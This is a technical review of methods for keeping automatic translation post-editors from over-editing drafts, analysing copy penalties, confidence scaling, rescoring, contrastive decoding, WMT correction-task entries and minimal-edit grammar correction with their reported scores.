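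On literature, Gemma 3 1B's TER fell toward the drafts' TER as λ rose but never got meaningfully below it in any of three training runs. The model had learned very little from the human editors. In a sample of 200 sentences that all needed editing, it copied the draft in 143 and reproduced the human post-edit in 8, and 7 of those 8 corrections were to punctuation. Giving the model the correct editing level for each sentence (none, minor or major), worked out from the human version, made TER even worse, at 27.29.

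The larger Gemma 3 4B scored 0.15 points below the drafts on the same text. Wijesiri and colleagues treat this as a marginal dip, but it comes from one training run, and the three runs of the 1B model with the penalty differed by as much as 0.16 points.

**Curves that level off above the draft.** The literature drafts have a TER of 24.98, and an exact copy would score the same, so NLLB-600M's curve levelling off near 29.8 means that the penalty failed to make the model copy. Wijesiri and colleagues conclude instead that the model over-edits literature too severely for a penalty to correct. On the poor drafts, setting λ to 14 raised this model's TER to 71.34, twelve points worse than the drafts.

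The penalty's design may be partly to blame. It allows the five tokens in the window to appear in any order and any number of times, and if the pointer has fallen behind, the window contains the wrong tokens. The pseudocode also makes no exception for the end-of-sentence token, so a strong penalty could keep the model from finishing. Whatever the cause, the developer would do better to return the unedited drafts than to use this model at any penalty strength.

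Real curves are also less smooth than those described above. In four of the data sets, a λ of 0.5 gave a worse TER than no penalty at all. On Tamil news, for example, TER rose from 21.77 to 24.24 before falling to 20.68 with λ at 5, so a sweep that stopped at 0.5 would have missed this improvement. Perhaps a weak penalty blocks some pieces of a new word and lets others through, leaving the word mangled.

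A dip in the curve is not enough by itself either. When the team replaced the Tamil drafts with worse ones from NLLB-1.3B, they got a curve they describe as U-shaped, with a minimum TER of 47.72. But the drafts themselves had a lower TER, 47.54, so by the team's own definition the model had made no useful corrections overall.

### Scaling the penalty by the model's confidence

A penalty of fixed strength blocks good corrections along with bad ones. If the model were more confident about its good corrections, the decoder could relax the penalty for those alone. Wijesiri and colleagues compare three ways of setting the penalty at step t:

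Static: λₜ = λ

Probability-scaled: λₜ = λ × (P_copy)^β

Entropy-scaled: λₜ = λ × (H / H_max)^γ

The static form ignores the model's confidence.

In the probability-scaled form, P_copy is the highest probability that the model gives to any token in the window. The penalty is therefore strong when a draft token has high probability and weak when most of the probability is on something else. This scaling rests on the assumption that a high probability of leaving the draft is a sign of a real error. Suppose λ is 2.5, β is 1, and all the probability is split between the best draft token and one new token. The static form keeps the draft token if its probability is above about 0.08, while the probability-scaled form keeps it only above about 0.31.

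In the entropy-scaled form, H is the entropy of the model's distribution. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, H_max, when all tokens are equally probable. The penalty disappears when H is 0, on the assumption that a fully confident prediction is correct. The exponents β and γ control how sharply the penalty changes with confidence.

The static form beat both scaled forms on all three data sets below, which suggests that confidence is not a good guide. The figures are TER for Gemma 3 1B, with each form at its best setting.

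| Penalty | Sinhala literature | Sinhala, poor drafts | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.85 | 56.89 | 22.24 |
| Entropy-scaled | 25.72 | 56.99 | 22.06 |
| Probability-scaled | 25.37 | 56.58 | 21.83 |
| Static | 24.98 | 55.21 | 21.73 |

Wijesiri and colleagues take this order as a sign that the model's confidence is unrelated to the quality of its edits. But the forms also differ in strength. On literature, the model's entropy was only 2 to 7 per cent of the maximum. At the tuned values of λ = 2.5 and γ = 2, the entropy-scaled penalty is therefore at most about 0.012, which lowers a new token's probability by about 1 per cent. A penalty this weak will score much like no penalty, whether or not confidence is a good guide to edit quality.

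A fourth form, which scales the penalty by the model's average confidence in everything it has written so far, gives a fairer comparison because the team raised λ as high as 60 to offset the small scaling factor. It scored 25.32 on literature, still worse than the static form. The team did not make this adjustment for the other two forms. On Marathi, the probability-scaled form was still improving at the largest λ they tried, so a higher value might have closed its gap of 0.10 points.

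### Confidence token by token

To examine confidence directly, the team also sorted every token the model generated without a penalty by whether it matched the draft and whether it matched the human post-edit. The table gives each group's share of the tokens, with the model's mean probability in brackets.

| Token | Literature | News | Poor drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct copy: matches both | 64.5% (0.95) | 87.0% (0.99) | 29.4% (0.90) |
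| Missed edit: matches only the draft | 29.0% (0.95) | 7.6% (0.97) | 36.9% (0.86) |
| Correct edit: matches only the human version | 1.2% (0.81) | 1.7% (0.95) | 5.3% (0.84) |
| Unnecessary edit | 5.2% (0.80) | 3.7% (0.90) | 28.4% (0.77) |

On literature, the model was as confident when it missed an error as when it correctly copied a good word. It also gave correct and unnecessary edits almost equal probabilities. Accepting only edits with a probability above 0.9 would keep about 140 of roughly 250 correct edits and about 640 of roughly 1,080 unnecessary ones, so the proportion of correct edits would fall slightly.

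This equality held only for literature. On news and on the poor drafts, correct edits had a mean probability 0.05 to 0.07 higher than unnecessary ones. The two groups still overlapped heavily, with 47 to 77 per cent of unnecessary edits above 0.9 across the three data sets. Confidence therefore helps a little to tell correct edits from unnecessary ones on those two, but probably not enough for a simple threshold to work.

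Wijesiri and colleagues define an unnecessary edit as a change to a draft word that was already right. But they sort every token into one of four groups, with no separate group for failed attempts to fix real errors or for good corrections worded differently from the human's, so these apparently count as unnecessary too. Some of the model's confident "unnecessary" edits may therefore be good, which would make its confidence look less reliable than it is.

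Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, also found that a translation model's uncertainty about its own words only weakly predicts which ones professional post-editors will change. On Italian and Dutch translations, the best uncertainty measure reached an F1 score of 0.34, against 0.27 for random guessing. The six editors who worked on the same translations often changed different words, and one editor's changes predicted another's with an average F1 of only 0.41.

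### Inconsistent post-edits as the suspected cause

Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that this kind of disagreement keeps the model from learning when to edit. In one of their examples, the Sinhala draft uses a loanword for "spider", and the editor replaces it with the native word. If another editor leaves such loanwords alone, the training data contains two different answers to the same problem. Without a consistent rule to learn, the model may copy the draft most of the time and guess the rest.

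The way the data was produced makes this plausible. *EnSiTa* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the project behind the Sinhala and Tamil post-edits, in which more than 110 translators took part over three years. The project aimed to produce good parallel text for training translation systems, not minimal corrections. Under the guidelines for Wikipedia articles, for instance, editors were to match the English punctuation where possible and write foreign names in Sinhala script.

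Such variation is common elsewhere. *DivEMT* (2022) found that translators differed widely in how many machine-translated sentences they accepted unchanged, and *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) found that editors changed translations that were already adequate and fluent. This variation doesn't prove that inconsistency made the Sinhala models fail, but Wijesiri and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that it did.

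The language model that sorted the literary edits classed almost the same share of the Wikipedia edits as stylistic changes or complete rewrites, 48.0 per cent against 49.5 for literature. But when the post-editor changed a sentence, TER rose by an average of 6.3 points on literature and fell by 1.1 on Wikipedia, so a large share of stylistic edits doesn't by itself ruin the training data. Draft quality can't fully explain the difference either, because the Marathi drafts had about the same TER as the literary ones and post-editing improved them.

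The amount of training data is a rival explanation. Literature had 5,728 training triplets and Wikipedia 17,471. Among the five Sinhala data sets, free editing with Gemma 3 1B raised TER only on the two with fewer than 6,000 triplets, while the other three had more than 10,000. When the team removed a random third of the literature data, TER under free editing worsened from 25.84 to 26.37. But size doesn't explain everything, because free editing also raised TER on Tamil Wikipedia articles, which had almost 24,000 triplets. Training on a Wikipedia sample as small as the literature set would help separate the two explanations, but the team did not try it.

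A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. If examples of one edit type push in conflicting directions, their gradients cancel and the average is short. In literary texts, stylistic edits had the shortest average gradient, 1.21, compared with 1.46 to 2.04 for the other types. The team reads this as a sign that the stylistic edits conflict with one another.

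Group size explains the pattern at least as well. The average of n unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n, and the stylistic group was the largest, with 82 examples. On the poor drafts, the average vectors ranged in length from 1.53 for 119 stylistic edits to 3.60 for 19 fluency edits. Multiplying each length by √n gives values between 15.2 and 16.7, which removes nearly all the difference between the types. On literature, the same correction puts stylistic edits in the middle of the range.

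The average gradients of different edit types were also more similar on literature (cosine similarity up to 0.275) than on the poor drafts (up to 0.051). Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. This fits the idea that the model can't distinguish the edit types on literature. However, the two data sets differ in both draft quality and consistency, and the measurements come from one trained model.

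The team removed all the literature examples that the language model had labelled as stylistic changes or complete rewrites, which left 3,818. They retrained Gemma 3 1B on these and, for comparison, on a random selection of the same size. The model trained on the filtered data had a TER of 26.74 with free editing, and its TER was never lower than the drafts' at any λ. The model trained on the random selection did slightly better, with a TER of 26.37 with free editing and 24.97 at best.

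Stylistic edits are therefore not the only problem, or at least removing them afterwards doesn't solve it. Wijesiri and colleagues conclude that the remaining corrections are also inconsistent. The result would look much the same if the model had too few examples, so it is evidence against the simplest explanation of the failure, but it doesn't confirm theirs.

The team acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. A direct test would have the same drafts post-edited twice, once by many editors free to make any changes they like and once under strict rules, and run the sweep on a model trained on each version. For new data, the team similarly advises having annotators separate necessary corrections from optional improvements as they work.

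That advice seems sensible even if the explanation is wrong. But a curve that never dips shows only that this model learned no useful corrections from this data. It doesn't show whether more data of the same kind would have helped.

### Good edits in different words

The penalty and TER both compare strings, so a failed sweep means only that the model's edits don't bring the text closer to one human's wording. A reader might still prefer some of those edits. Wijesiri and colleagues checked three of their curves with BLEU and chrF++ and found the same shapes, but these scores also compare strings with the same human post-edit, and nobody judged the quality of the models' output.

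This gap matters most for large language models. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) found that most of their post-edits are paraphrases, which word-overlap scores capture poorly. Lavie and colleagues also found that corrections that improved a translation in the 2025 WMT correction task often moved it away from the human reference.

Wijesiri and colleagues gave 200 of the literary drafts to GPT-5.2, a 2025 model. In one set-up, where it first had to decide whether each draft contained a genuine error, it chose to edit 192, while the human editors had changed only 146. Its edits raised the TER from 28.82 to between 34.93 and 37.92, depending on the prompt. The team concludes that a more capable model doesn't solve the problem. That is true if the aim is to match these editors, but without human judgements nobody knows how many of GPT-5.2's sentences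 were worse than the drafts and how many were just different.

The tests are also limited. Except for Gemma 3 1B and the unpenalized models on literature, nearly all results come from a single training run. The team did not run the sweep on a high-resource pair such as English–German, where developers have far more data and most earlier penalties originated.

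## Other ways to hold a post-editor to its source and draft

A penalty on new words can't detect omissions or changes of meaning. It also protects wrong draft words as strongly as right ones, and it works only if the developer can adjust the model's token scores. Other methods deal with one or more of these limits.

### Catching omissions

The simplest way to re-rank finished candidates, as Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz suggested, is to add a reward for overlap recall:

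final score = average log-probability per token + μ × (draft words kept / all draft words)

If the draft is "the valve must not be opened", an exact copy keeps 6/6 of the words and a version without "not" keeps 5/6. With μ at 0.6, this gives the copy an advantage of 0.1, so the version without "not" wins only if its average log-probability is more than 0.1 higher.

In the menu example, recall gives the same reward to the human post-edit, the version with "aus" and the version that just deletes "festlegen", because each keeps seven of the eight draft words. It also gives the dangerous valve instruction a higher reward than the correct paraphrase, "do not open the valve".

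Google's 2016 neural translation system used attention instead of string matching, so it could check a translation against a source in another language. Its coverage penalty adds up the attention that each source word received while the decoder wrote the translation:

coverage = β × Σᵢ log(min(total attention on source word i, 1))

A source word with an attention total of 1 or more incurs no penalty. Suppose a four-word sentence has a three-word translation with attention totals of 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1. With β at 0.2, the translation's coverage score is −0.48, nearly all of it from the last source word. A four-word translation with totals of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 scores −0.02. After the adjustment for length, the shorter translation has to be about 1.6 times as probable as the longer one to rank higher.

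This depends on attention showing which source words the decoder has translated. In the Transformer that Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined, attention often fell on the full stop or the end token, so a correctly translated word could look untranslated.

A third check asks how well another model can reconstruct the source from the translation:

final score = log P(translation | source) + μ × log P(source | translation)

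In *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a translation model to rebuild its source and used the reconstruction score to choose among candidates. Suppose the valve instruction comes from a German sentence containing "nicht" ("not"). A model translating back into German might give "nicht" a probability of 0.9 if the English contains "not" and 0.02 if it doesn't. With μ at 0.3, the penalty for omitting "not" is 1.14. "Do not open the valve" also makes "nicht" probable, so a paraphrase that recall would penalize can still score well on reconstruction.

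Reconstruction also misses some errors. The source is very easy to reconstruct from a candidate that copies it word for word, although such a candidate translates nothing. Reconstruction may also barely penalize additions, because adding the name North Korea to a translation hardly makes the original sentence harder to recover.

### Comparing the right source with a wrong one

When a translation model hallucinates, its output is often about as probable with some other source sentence. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2024) used this in source-contrastive decoding, which scores each token with the real source and again with a random one:

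score(w) = log P(w | real source, output so far) − λ × log P(w | random source, output so far)

Take three possible tokens, with λ at 0.7:

| Token | Probability with the real source | Probability with a random source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic word | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.27 |
| Correct word | 0.3 | 0.01 | 2.02 |
| Very unlikely word | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2.76 |

The contrast ranks the correct word above the generic one that ordinary decoding would choose. The last row shows a risk, which is that a word can score high just because it is extremely improbable with the random source. A developer can avoid this by considering only tokens that have a reasonable probability with the real source.

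The same researchers also subtracted a score for the wrong target language. They tested the methods on two multilingual translation models in 57 translation directions. On average, the methods reduced the number of very poor translations (chrF2 below 10) by 67 to 83 per cent and repetitive hallucinations by 75 to 92 per cent. They require no retraining, but the decoder has to process every contrasting input as well as the real one.

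Those experiments involved translation, but a post-editor could use the same contrast by replacing the source with a random one and keeping the draft. In the menu example, this would remove the evidence for "Satz", while "aus" would remain probable because it comes from the draft alone, so the contrast should favour "Satz". However, correct draft words are also probable with either source, so the contrast would weaken the model's tendency to copy them. A post-editor would probably need a string-matching penalty as well.

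### Protecting only the correct draft words

The 2016 penalty exempts the incorrect word "festlegen" as well as the seven correct words around it. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, used a word-level quality estimator to label each draft word as good or bad, and required the decoder to include the good words in its output. This constraint improved TER by 0.65 points for English–German, 1.86 for English–Hindi and 1.44 for English–Marathi, compared with the same post-editors without it.

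Wijesiri and colleagues' moving-window penalty improved on free editing by 0.51 points for English–Marathi, but they used a different post-editor, so the two gains don't show which method is better.

Forcing the decoder to keep words is risky when the labels are wrong. If the estimator labels "festlegen" as good, the decoder must keep it, however strongly the source supports a correction. With a penalty, the decoder can still replace the word if the correction is probable enough. Error detection on recent translations is poor. In the 2025 task on marking errors, Lavie and colleagues compared the markings of automatic systems with those of human annotators, character by character. The system with the best overall F1 score found about 11 per cent of the text that people had marked as wrong. A decoder forced to keep everything this system left unmarked would preserve nearly nine-tenths of that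 text.

Human annotators also disagreed about the errors, and a second group found only 48 per cent of those the first had marked. Most of the drafts came from language models, whose errors may be harder to locate than those in Deoghare and colleagues' drafts.

A developer could also use the labels to refine a string-matching penalty by exempting only the draft words labelled good. The penalty would then apply equally to "Festlegen" and "Satz". A good word mislabelled as bad would lose its exemption, but the decoder could still choose it.

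### When the token scores are out of reach

All the decoding methods above need token probabilities, attention weights or control over the search. Commercial language models often provide none of these. In 2025, OpenAI's Chat Completions interface let developers add a bias to chosen tokens for some models, but not for its reasoning models. Anthropic's interface had no such setting.

If an interface accepts token biases, a developer can imitate the 2016 penalty by adding the same positive number to the logit of every token in the draft. This has the same effect as subtracting that number from all other tokens' logits. The end-of-text token also needs the bias, or the model may fail to stop. Because the biases stay fixed for the whole output, this method can't use a moving window.

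Otherwise, the developer has to rely on instructions, a choice between finished outputs, or a second model that checks the first. The entries in the 2025 WMT correction task tried all three. The table shows their average gain in reference-free COMET and their average change in BLEURT, a learned score that compares a text with a human reference.

| Method | COMET gain | BLEURT change |
|---|---|---|
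| Choose the best of several new translations and the draft (Padmanabhan) | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Improve fluency, reasoning in steps (Phrase) | 0.003 | −0.011 |
| Explain the errors, then correct them (Sharma) | −0.006 | −0.024 |
| Correct errors only (Phrase) | −0.006 | −0.118 |
| Improve fluency (Phrase) | −0.010 | −0.116 |
| Replace only the marked errors (Padmanabhan) | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| Organisers' baseline: translate again | 0.000 | 0.003 |
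| Organisers' baseline: edit using quality estimates | 0.000 | −0.004 |

*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes the entries at the top and bottom of the ranking. In the winning entry, up to six small open language models translated each source sentence from scratch. COMETKiwi then scored their translations and the original draft, and the system returned whichever scored highest. It kept the draft in 2,829 of about 6,000 cases and chose a translation by TowerPlus-9B, a model trained for translation, in 2,836.

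The organisers measured the gain with the same COMETKiwi model. Because the draft was always among the candidates, the winner's gain could not be negative on any sentence. Choosing by a noisy score also raises that score even when quality stays the same. Suppose two translations are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring 0.80 or 0.84. Each averages 0.82, but the higher of the two scores averages 0.83.

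The organisers' retranslation baseline, which used one model and no selection, produced no average gain. Selection therefore probably accounts for much of the winner's lead, although the models also differed. The small rise in BLEURT suggests some real improvement, but there was no human evaluation. Padmanabhan describes the approach as a test of how high such selection can push the metric, and says it is impractical because it generates so many translations.

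The entry that replaced only marked errors cut the marked words out of the draft and used TowerPlus-9B to fill the blanks. It didn't change drafts with a quality score of at least 0.90, and in those scoring between 0.50 and 0.90 it ignored minor errors if there were also more serious ones. Some outputs contained leftover text from the prompt. The system returned its correction even when COMETKiwi scored the draft higher. If it had fallen back on the draft as the winner did, its gain could not have been negative either. The contest therefore doesn't show that retranslating is better than making small corrections.

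Sharma (2025), in *Leveraging QE-based Explanations for Quality-Informed Corrections*, had one model explain the marked errors and another, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correct them. Sharma reports consistent improvements in TER but gives no scores for the uncorrected drafts. The organisers found a gain of 0.019 for Icelandic and losses in the other five languages.

The Phrase entry that was told to correct only errors had the highest Gain-to-Edit Ratio for Icelandic, but its BLEURT score for that language fell by 0.075. The organisers also published changes in chrF, but these are hard to trust because the winner replaced more than half of the drafts, yet its reported change is exactly zero in five of the six languages.

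The ratios are uncertain too. For Icelandic, the organisers' figures imply that the winner made roughly 1.4 edits per draft word, but Padmanabhan's imply about 0.3, assuming Padmanabhan's TER runs from 0 to 100. The lower figure is more believable because the system left nearly half of all drafts unchanged.

### A contract between two models

*Diagnose, Then Repair* describes a system built at Amazon that restricts a post-editor by instruction. One language model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists the errors in a draft, giving the type, severity, exact words and a suggested replacement for each. A second model then rewrites the draft under an "edit contract", a part of the prompt that tells it to fix only the listed errors and leave everything else unchanged. If the list is empty, the draft stays the same.

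The drafts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations of e-commerce text, with 5,000 test segments for each of six languages. In the fullest version, the first model also received similar source segments with their approved translations. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the post-editor:

| Set-up | COMET, German | COMETKiwi, German | COMET, Chinese | COMETKiwi, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
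| Draft | 86.39 | 82.66 | 87.76 | 81.60 |
| Basic error-finding prompt | 86.47 | 82.65 | 87.97 | 81.70 |
| With a description of error types and the contract | 86.57 | 82.66 | 88.86 | 81.67 |
| With retrieved translations as well | 89.93 | 84.50 | 90.80 | 83.19 |

Most of the improvement came from the retrieved translations. The contract and the description of error types together added 0.10 COMET points for German and 0.89 for Chinese, and barely changed the COMETKiwi scores.

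The paper also concludes that using separate models to find and fix errors works better than using one model for both, but its full results are evenly split. The two-model setup had higher COMET scores for German, Spanish and Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone had higher scores for French, Italian and Japanese. The paper says that separating the tasks reduces unnecessary rewriting, but it doesn't report how much either setup changed the drafts, so this claim is untested.

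The second model writes out the whole translation again, so it can change words it was supposed to keep. A program could instead insert the suggested replacements directly, which would guarantee that the other words stay the same. That would sometimes leave grammatical errors, for instance when a new noun needs a different article, so a model might still be useful for those cases.

More rounds of editing did not help. When seven models each revised the German output a second time, COMET fell for five, stayed the same for one and rose by 0.14 for the other. In a test of 50 segments, finding and correcting the errors took an average of 17.6 seconds per segment, most of it spent on the first model's diagnosis.

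*North Small Translate* reports a similar procedure in which one model drafts a translation, marks its errors and corrects them. On the 2026 WMT test set, the score from a language-model judge rose from 83.6 to 84.4. But on a separate test, the share of prescribed terms that appeared in the translation fell from 89.7 to 87.9 per cent. The editing step may have replaced some of these terms. A string check can catch such replacements even if a judge rates the new wording highly.

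### Edits that people prefer

*Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* provides the human judgements that most of these experiments lack. GPT-4o-mini post-edited English–Korean translations, once with only the sentence and its draft and once with the whole document as well. Its instructions asked for fluent, natural and faithful text, but not for minimal changes. Three professional translators then ranked five versions of 886 segments. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

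| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the document | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini without the document | 2.39 |
| Human post-edit | 2.58 |
| Human translation | 3.32 |
| Machine draft | 4.49 |

The ranks of two versions had to differ by at least about 0.19 for the difference to be significant. The translators significantly preferred the edits GPT-4o-mini made with the document to the human post-edits, and their preference for the edits it made without the document was borderline. Including the document did not significantly change the model's rank, although it increased the average length of input and output from 284 tokens to 15,696.

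The string scores barely reflect this improvement. Editing without the document lowered TER against the human post-edits only from 74.77 to 70.52. Such large distances also suggest that the human editors had not started from these drafts. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini could produce translations professionals liked at least as much as the human versions, but not that it could make the small corrections a careful post-editor would make.

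The finding that most of the edits were paraphrases is less secure. The paper infers it from automatic scores, because adding the document often changed the wording much more than it changed the COMET score. But COMET can miss changes of meaning. With the document in its prompt, Llama 3 8B sometimes copied unrelated material from elsewhere in the text. For example, it expanded the headline "A final push for female equality" into a passage about the World Bank's plans. Outputs like this still scored around 0.78 on COMET, so someone would have to read a sample to establish how many edits were harmless.

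### Minimal edits within one language

In grammar correction too, a model often has to correct a learner's mistakes but leave acceptable, if slightly awkward, sentences alone. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, trained a language model to do this by including more sentences that needed no correction in its training data.

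They trained Gemma 2 9B on three versions of two English learner datasets. One version contained only sentences with errors, and another kept the original mixture, in which about a third of the sentences were correct. For the third, they turned every pair such as "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat" into two training examples, one with the correction and one with the corrected sentence as both input and output. This raised the share of correct inputs to about 60 per cent.

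| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.74 | 58.79 | 60.34 |
| Original mixture | 68.99 | 57.12 | 66.24 |
| Extra correct sentences | 71.42 | 53.42 | 66.92 |

Developers often train post-editors only on corrections that improve the draft. The training data for *North Small Translate*, for example, included a draft and its correction only if the correction raised the quality score. Such pairs teach a model to edit but include no examples of drafts it should leave unchanged.

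Staruch and colleagues then trained a model first on sentences with errors and afterwards only on correct ones. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, controlled how cautious it became in this last stage. These results are for models that had also received the extra correct sentences in the first dataset:

| Learning rate in the last stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
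|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.10 | 58.33 | 63.62 |
| 0.0000002 | 69.22 | 56.40 | 66.21 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.52 | 50.10 | 67.23 |
| 0.0000004 | 76.74 | 43.49 | 66.57 |
| 0.0000005 | 78.88 | 31.78 | 60.85 |

The learning rate has much the same effect here as λ in a string-matching penalty, but changing it requires another round of training, while changing λ requires only another decoding pass. Results are also sensitive to the learning rate, and Staruch and colleagues warn that developers have to tune it again for a new model or dataset.

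Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, encouraged over-editing and then removed the excess. They told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could, then trained a smaller model on the original sentence and GPT-3.5's version together. Some training targets were the full human corrections. Others kept only the GPT-3.5 changes that matched the human ones and restored the original wording elsewhere.

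On a standard English test set, GPT-3.5's corrections had a precision of 51.9 and a recall of 69.4. The smaller model raised precision to 78.0, while recall fell only to 67.8. Unlike a string-matching penalty, it had learned which kinds of changes to undo. The same approach might work for translation drafts if the human post-edits are consistent enough to learn from. On the Sinhala literary data, such a model might face the same difficulty as the original post-editor.

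None of these experiments with language models compared its method with a string-matching penalty. The closest comparison comes from Wijesiri and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 made the TER worse with every prompt they tried. A proper comparison would test an instruction, a penalty, extra unchanged examples and word-level quality estimates separately on the same post-editor and drafts, with each method tuned on the same held-out data. Translators would then have to judge the results.

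### Deciding not to edit

As translation systems improve, more drafts need no correction. *North Small Translate* reports a human evaluation of another strong system in nine widely used languages. Only 24.0 per cent of its translated segments from the 2026 WMT test set contained a major error. Some of the others had minor errors, but a post-editor that changes nearly every segment will often change text that was already good.

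A detector of the kind that WMT's 2026 task evaluates could make this decision before any editing begins. Suppose 400 of 1,000 drafts are free of errors. The detector labels 300 of those correctly, but also labels 100 flawed drafts as error-free. Its Matthews correlation coefficient is:

(300 × 500 − 100 × 100) / √(400 × 400 × 600 × 600) = 0.58

Suppose the post-editor spoils 40 per cent of the good drafts it receives and improves half of the flawed ones. Editing every draft spoils 160 and improves 300, a net gain of 140. Editing only the drafts the detector passes on spoils 40 and improves 250, a net gain of 210. The detector helps even though it makes 200 mistakes. With a post-editor that rarely damages good drafts, the same detector could do more harm than good, because it would still withhold 100 flawed drafts.

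A system can also apply quality estimation after editing, to choose between the draft and the proposed correction. Padmanabhan took the idea for the winning 2025 system from a 2024 WMT entry that did this. This method can reject a bad correction to a flawed draft, which a detector that checks only the draft can't do. But the post-editor has to process every draft first, and the choice depends on how accurate the quality estimator is.

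Another option is to let a translator decide whether to change the draft. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) showed professional English–Dutch translators where an automatic post-editor would change a draft, and in some cases what it would write. The translators found the suggestions pleasant to work with, but were no faster and produced no better translations than with ordinary post-editing.
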